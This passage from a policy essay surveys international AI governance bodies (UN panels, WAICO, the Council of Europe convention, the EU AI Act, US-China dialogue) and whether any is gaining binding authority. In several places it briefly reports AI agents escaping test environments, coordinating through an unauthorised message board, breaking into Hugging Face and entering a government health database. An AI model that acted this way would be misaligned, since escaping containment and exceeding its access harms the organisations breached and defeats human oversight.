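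The growth of the chip stock strengthens this reply. If total capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made after a register began would hold about 70 per cent of the world's compute after one year and 91 per cent after two. Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden chips are the hardest part of enforcement, and an early register would keep that problem from growing but would not remove it. Judging by Liang's figures, the chips in use in mid-2026 had the capacity of roughly 44 million H100s, and even 1 per cent of those would be enough for a very large secret project. A register could make a later ban enforceable, but governments would still have to agree to the ban.

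Designers of a full authority reply that danger can speed up agreement. The UN set up its Atomic Energy Commission only five months after Hiroshima, and the United States proposed a world authority five months after that. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, name two conditions that help radical proposals gain support: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international affairs. AI may well be such a technology, and a frightening incident could create the sense of crisis.

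The record supports only part of this. Fear led to the Baruch Plan but didn't persuade Stalin to accept it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the world had already seen what atomic bombs did to two cities, while the risk of an AI accident is subtle and can sound far-fetched. Beijing might see a warning that convinced Washington as an excuse to preserve the American lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* includes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would be.

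A crisis would also do little to speed up the engineering. Governments might sign a treaty within weeks of a disaster, but the recording equipment would take months to install at best, and the meters inside chips would take years. If nobody had started building them beforehand, the signatories would have to rely on satellites, visiting inspectors and their own spies.

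## Whether today's AI bodies are moving toward binding power

Governments have been creating AI bodies since 2020, so it is possible to check whether any has started to grow in the way Haas described. If one had, governments might have given it a new power, companies or ministries might be lobbying to strengthen it, or a court or secretariat might have stretched its mandate. Most are less than three years old. The Coal and Steel Community had been open for almost five years when its members signed the Treaties of Rome, so a lack of growth so far is fairly weak evidence against the incremental position.

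| Body or law | Task | Members | How it decides | Money | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN scientific panel | A yearly report on civilian AI | 40 experts | No voting rule in its mandate | Existing UN resources and gifts | 2 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Two days of discussion a year | All 193 UN members | It takes no decisions | Existing UN resources and gifts | 1 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Technical cooperation and help for poorer countries | 38 founding members | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | Members' dues, gifts and project income | Not yet open; 3 at most |
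| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared methods for testing models | 10 founding members, without China | By agreement | Each member pays its own costs | 2 to 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI, now part of the OECD | Research and guidance | 44 countries | Consensus | Mostly OECD funds | 3 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Open to European and other states | Every party must accept an amendment | Council of Europe and other parties | 4 once in force |
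| EU AI Act | Rules for AI sold in the EU | 27 states | Majority votes; the Commission enforces | EU and national budgets | 6 |
| US–China AI dialogue | Exchanging views on risks and benefits | 2 | Both must agree | None of its own | 1 |

### Science and talk at the United Nations

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote, and governments carefully limited both. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's forty members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with at most two from any country or employer. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Neither body may deal with military AI.

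The consensus ended when the Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, cast one of the two votes against, opposing even a level 2 body.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that safeguards can't keep pace with what AI can do, and that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Tony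 Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, likewise argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels wither if they lose the balance between scientific independence and political support.

The panel has slightly widened the range of subjects it covers. In July it was planning short briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different kinds of regulation work. By late September it had also published one on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The brief described how agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The panel didn't need permission to write it, because its mandate allows briefs on whatever it thinks necessary.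 But it has no power to make OpenAI hand over its records, and nobody has proposed giving it that power.

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments were the only group to give first priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack computers, skills and expertise. Most other groups put safety first. Agencies tend to grow in the direction their members want, so a successful Dialogue would more likely lead to a development fund than to an inspectorate.

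The co-chairs of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says they saw views converging in four areas. Two of the shared views were that AI holds promise if people weigh its risks, and that unequal access to computing power and skills affects which countries can benefit. A government can agree with both without changing anything it does.

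At the second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, the co-chairs have the harder job of consulting governments and seeking "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI internationally. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, notes that including every country gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. No third session is scheduled. The General Assembly can extend the Dialogue and the panel when it reviews its digital policies at the annual session that opens in September 2027, but their supporters will first have to argue for keeping them.

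### Two treaties short of ratifications

China has gone further than the UN by founding a treaty organisation. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records a second signing two weeks later, with representatives of Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. WAICO had 38 founding members by November, when China became the first to ratify, according to the state news agency's report *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026).

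The WAICO agreement takes effect after three ratifications. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, a Council of all the members tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 38 states ratify, 26 will make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could outvote the other eight. Members pool more decision-making power than in most AI bodies, but a majority would have little to impose. The Council's functions include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, coordinating strategies and standards, and sharing good practice. Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles without a new treaty, though none of the functions he lists involves giving orders to members. The organisation will deal only with civilian AI.

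Two features of WAICO leave some room for its authority to grow. First, its purposes are open-ended and include addressing the risks of AI together. Open-ended purposes were associated with growing authority in the regional blocs that Lenz and colleagues studied, but WAICO is not a regional bloc, and its members range from Serbia to Indonesia. Second, WAICO may earn money from its projects and accept gifts from companies, so its secretariat could come to depend less on governments' dues. The High Authority was much more independent in this way because it could tax coal and steel.

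No Western country has joined WAICO. Experts at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought it was more about appearances than commitments, and one suggested that China had helped poorer countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. WAICO currently has no standards, but companies might eventually lobby it if its standards determined which products they could sell in member countries.

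Another treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, has been open for signature longer and covers more demanding subjects. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, also wrote it for like-minded states elsewhere (Council of Europe, 2024), and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Parties promise that AI will respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its use. They can choose how far to apply the treaty's rules to private companies, as long as they address the risks in some way. The treaty does not cover defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

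The convention needs five ratifications, and Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that it had none. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) shows that in June 2025 the Commission asked EU governments to conclude it. Even in force, the convention would have no court, so a ruling like *Van Gend en Loos* could not arise under the convention itself. Parties would report to a conference and settle disputes by negotiation, and an amendment would need every party's acceptance.

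### Technical work without authority

The network of AI safety institutes is the closest of these bodies to Mitrany's model. Its members share a practical problem, since two teams that test the same AI model in different ways may disagree about whether it is dangerous. The network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 and has run joint tests to see where its members' results diverge.

After two years, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is still far from the inspecting agency Belfield hoped it would become. It has no treaty, no common budget and no power over companies. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety" and describes the laboratory work more accurately, but it doesn't suggest that the network is becoming an inspectorate.

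The institutes cannot give a network powers that they lack at home. The American one, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under voluntary agreements. It signed these with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In June President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before a release and rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the order gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and left the Center's parent institute with a consultative role. The network's most important member has therefore lost influence within its own government.

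The Global Partnership on AI has a longer history and has come no closer to binding power. In 2018 France and Canada proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The United States at first stayed away because it suspected a step towards regulation. It joined in 2020, when the project had become a partnership with a secretariat at the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich democracies. Expert working groups ran projects on subjects such as data and the future of work. In July 2024 members merged the partnership into the OECD's own AI programme, which gave it 44 member countries and a more stable home. The OECD's AI principles, which date from 2019, are still a non-binding recommendation.

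The OECD also runs a scheme under which companies publish reports on how they manage AI risks, following a code that the G7 adopted in 2023. It updated the scheme in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in their declarations at Évian a month later. Reporting remains voluntary, so the scheme is an example of what Schmitter called spill-around, in which an institution does more without gaining authority.

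Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by June 2026. Its declaration is not binding, but one of its projects might matter more. The State Department is offering to fund a system that would check the origin of chips and other goods and speed them through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Several AI proposals need a chip register, which would use similar records. But officials designed the system to make trade faster, and a government would have to decide to use it to control chips.

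Pax Silica also shows where power over frontier AI currently lies. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. No international body had a say in that decision. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, which is probably prudent.

### The exception in Brussels

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, from the general-purpose models that many of them run on. National authorities supervise most systems, while the European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office.

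The EU's AI Act requires a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to document how it trained and tested the model, inform the businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Companies have more duties for models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The company then has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

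The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can tell a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover, which would be up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The company can appeal to the EU's courts.

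Governments do not vote on any of these steps, and the rules cover American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe. This puts the EU at level 6, and it is the only international body with that authority over frontier developers. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or a qualified majority of governments objects within three months. The WTO's founders similarly made trade rulings take effect by default.

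The EU's AI Act relies on authority that governments had already built for other purposes. It rests mainly on the EU's power to replace differing national rules with common ones for the single market. When officials drafted the Act in 2021, majority voting on such rules and the primacy of EU law were already in place, and the Commission had decades of practice in fining companies that broke competition rules.

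The voting rule probably mattered too. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, the three largest economies in the EU, proposed that model developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The three had enough population to block the law, but blocking it also required a fourth country. They gave way, and all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

The EU's AI Act is good evidence for functional spillover. Twenty-seven different AI laws would have split the existing single market, so governments had a practical reason to regulate together. The Act is much weaker evidence that an AI body can start with shared testing and work up to binding powers, because in Europe the powers came first. A new organisation in Shanghai or Geneva has no single market to protect and no national judges who already enforce its law.

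Haas's other kinds of spillover are harder to find. Organised interests did lobby Brussels, but for less regulation. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that the Commission had backed as a way to comply with the rules on models, though the Act still binds it. In August President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American firms.

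The companies got part of what they wanted. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2028, a year later than planned. The duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

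The same amendment contains the clearest case of officials seeking more power. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have the AI Office supervise many systems whose maker also built the underlying model, which national authorities would otherwise largely supervise. Governments accepted this in their negotiating position but wanted national authorities to keep supervising uses by police, border guards, courts and banks. The EU's authority over AI was therefore growing even as some of its rules were being delayed.

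The Act also does not cover the dangers that concern most designers of an AI authority. It excludes military systems and national security, and it generally does not apply to testing and development before a model reaches the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped during a test of unreleased models, so a government would have needed a different law to regulate that test.

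### What governments said in New York

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. The report also describes a Security Council meeting that might have mattered more. On 23 September France, which held the Council's presidency, convened its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

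France argued that AI falls within the Security Council's remit because it gives more people access to dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Accepting this argument would extend the remit of a body that already has level 5 authority. The Council could then order every UN member to regulate frontier AI, as it ordered them to act against terrorist financing in 2001, unless the United States or China vetoed the order. The United States and China took opposite positions at the meeting.

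Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His government is therefore watching for the gradual move from cooperation to governance that functionalists such as Mitrany rely on, and means to stop it early. Mitrany's method works less well when the strongest state anticipates this move and opposes it.

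The September meeting was a briefing, and the Council issued no orders. That month's declaration on human control is not binding. These debates have not given any body a new power, but they have changed what diplomats discuss, which may make a later decision easier.

### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round under President Biden. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, agreeing to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, US agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They confirmed it during Xi's visit to Washington in September.

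The United States and China each published an account of their September agreement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange to take place by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same two steps but uses the term AI. The difference is mostly vocabulary, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, quotes both governments' wording. Each government's passage is three sentences long, and neither defines an incident or requires anyone to report one. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two countries also agreed to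 speed up work on military crisis communications.

The channel is at level 1, but it is useful: if an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese networks, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. Scher and colleagues put such secure channels in the second stage of their path to a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit their missiles.

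The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the gap between what officials said and what they put in writing grew. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, so if either army later lets an AI system make such a decision alone, the other government can cite only Bessent's account.
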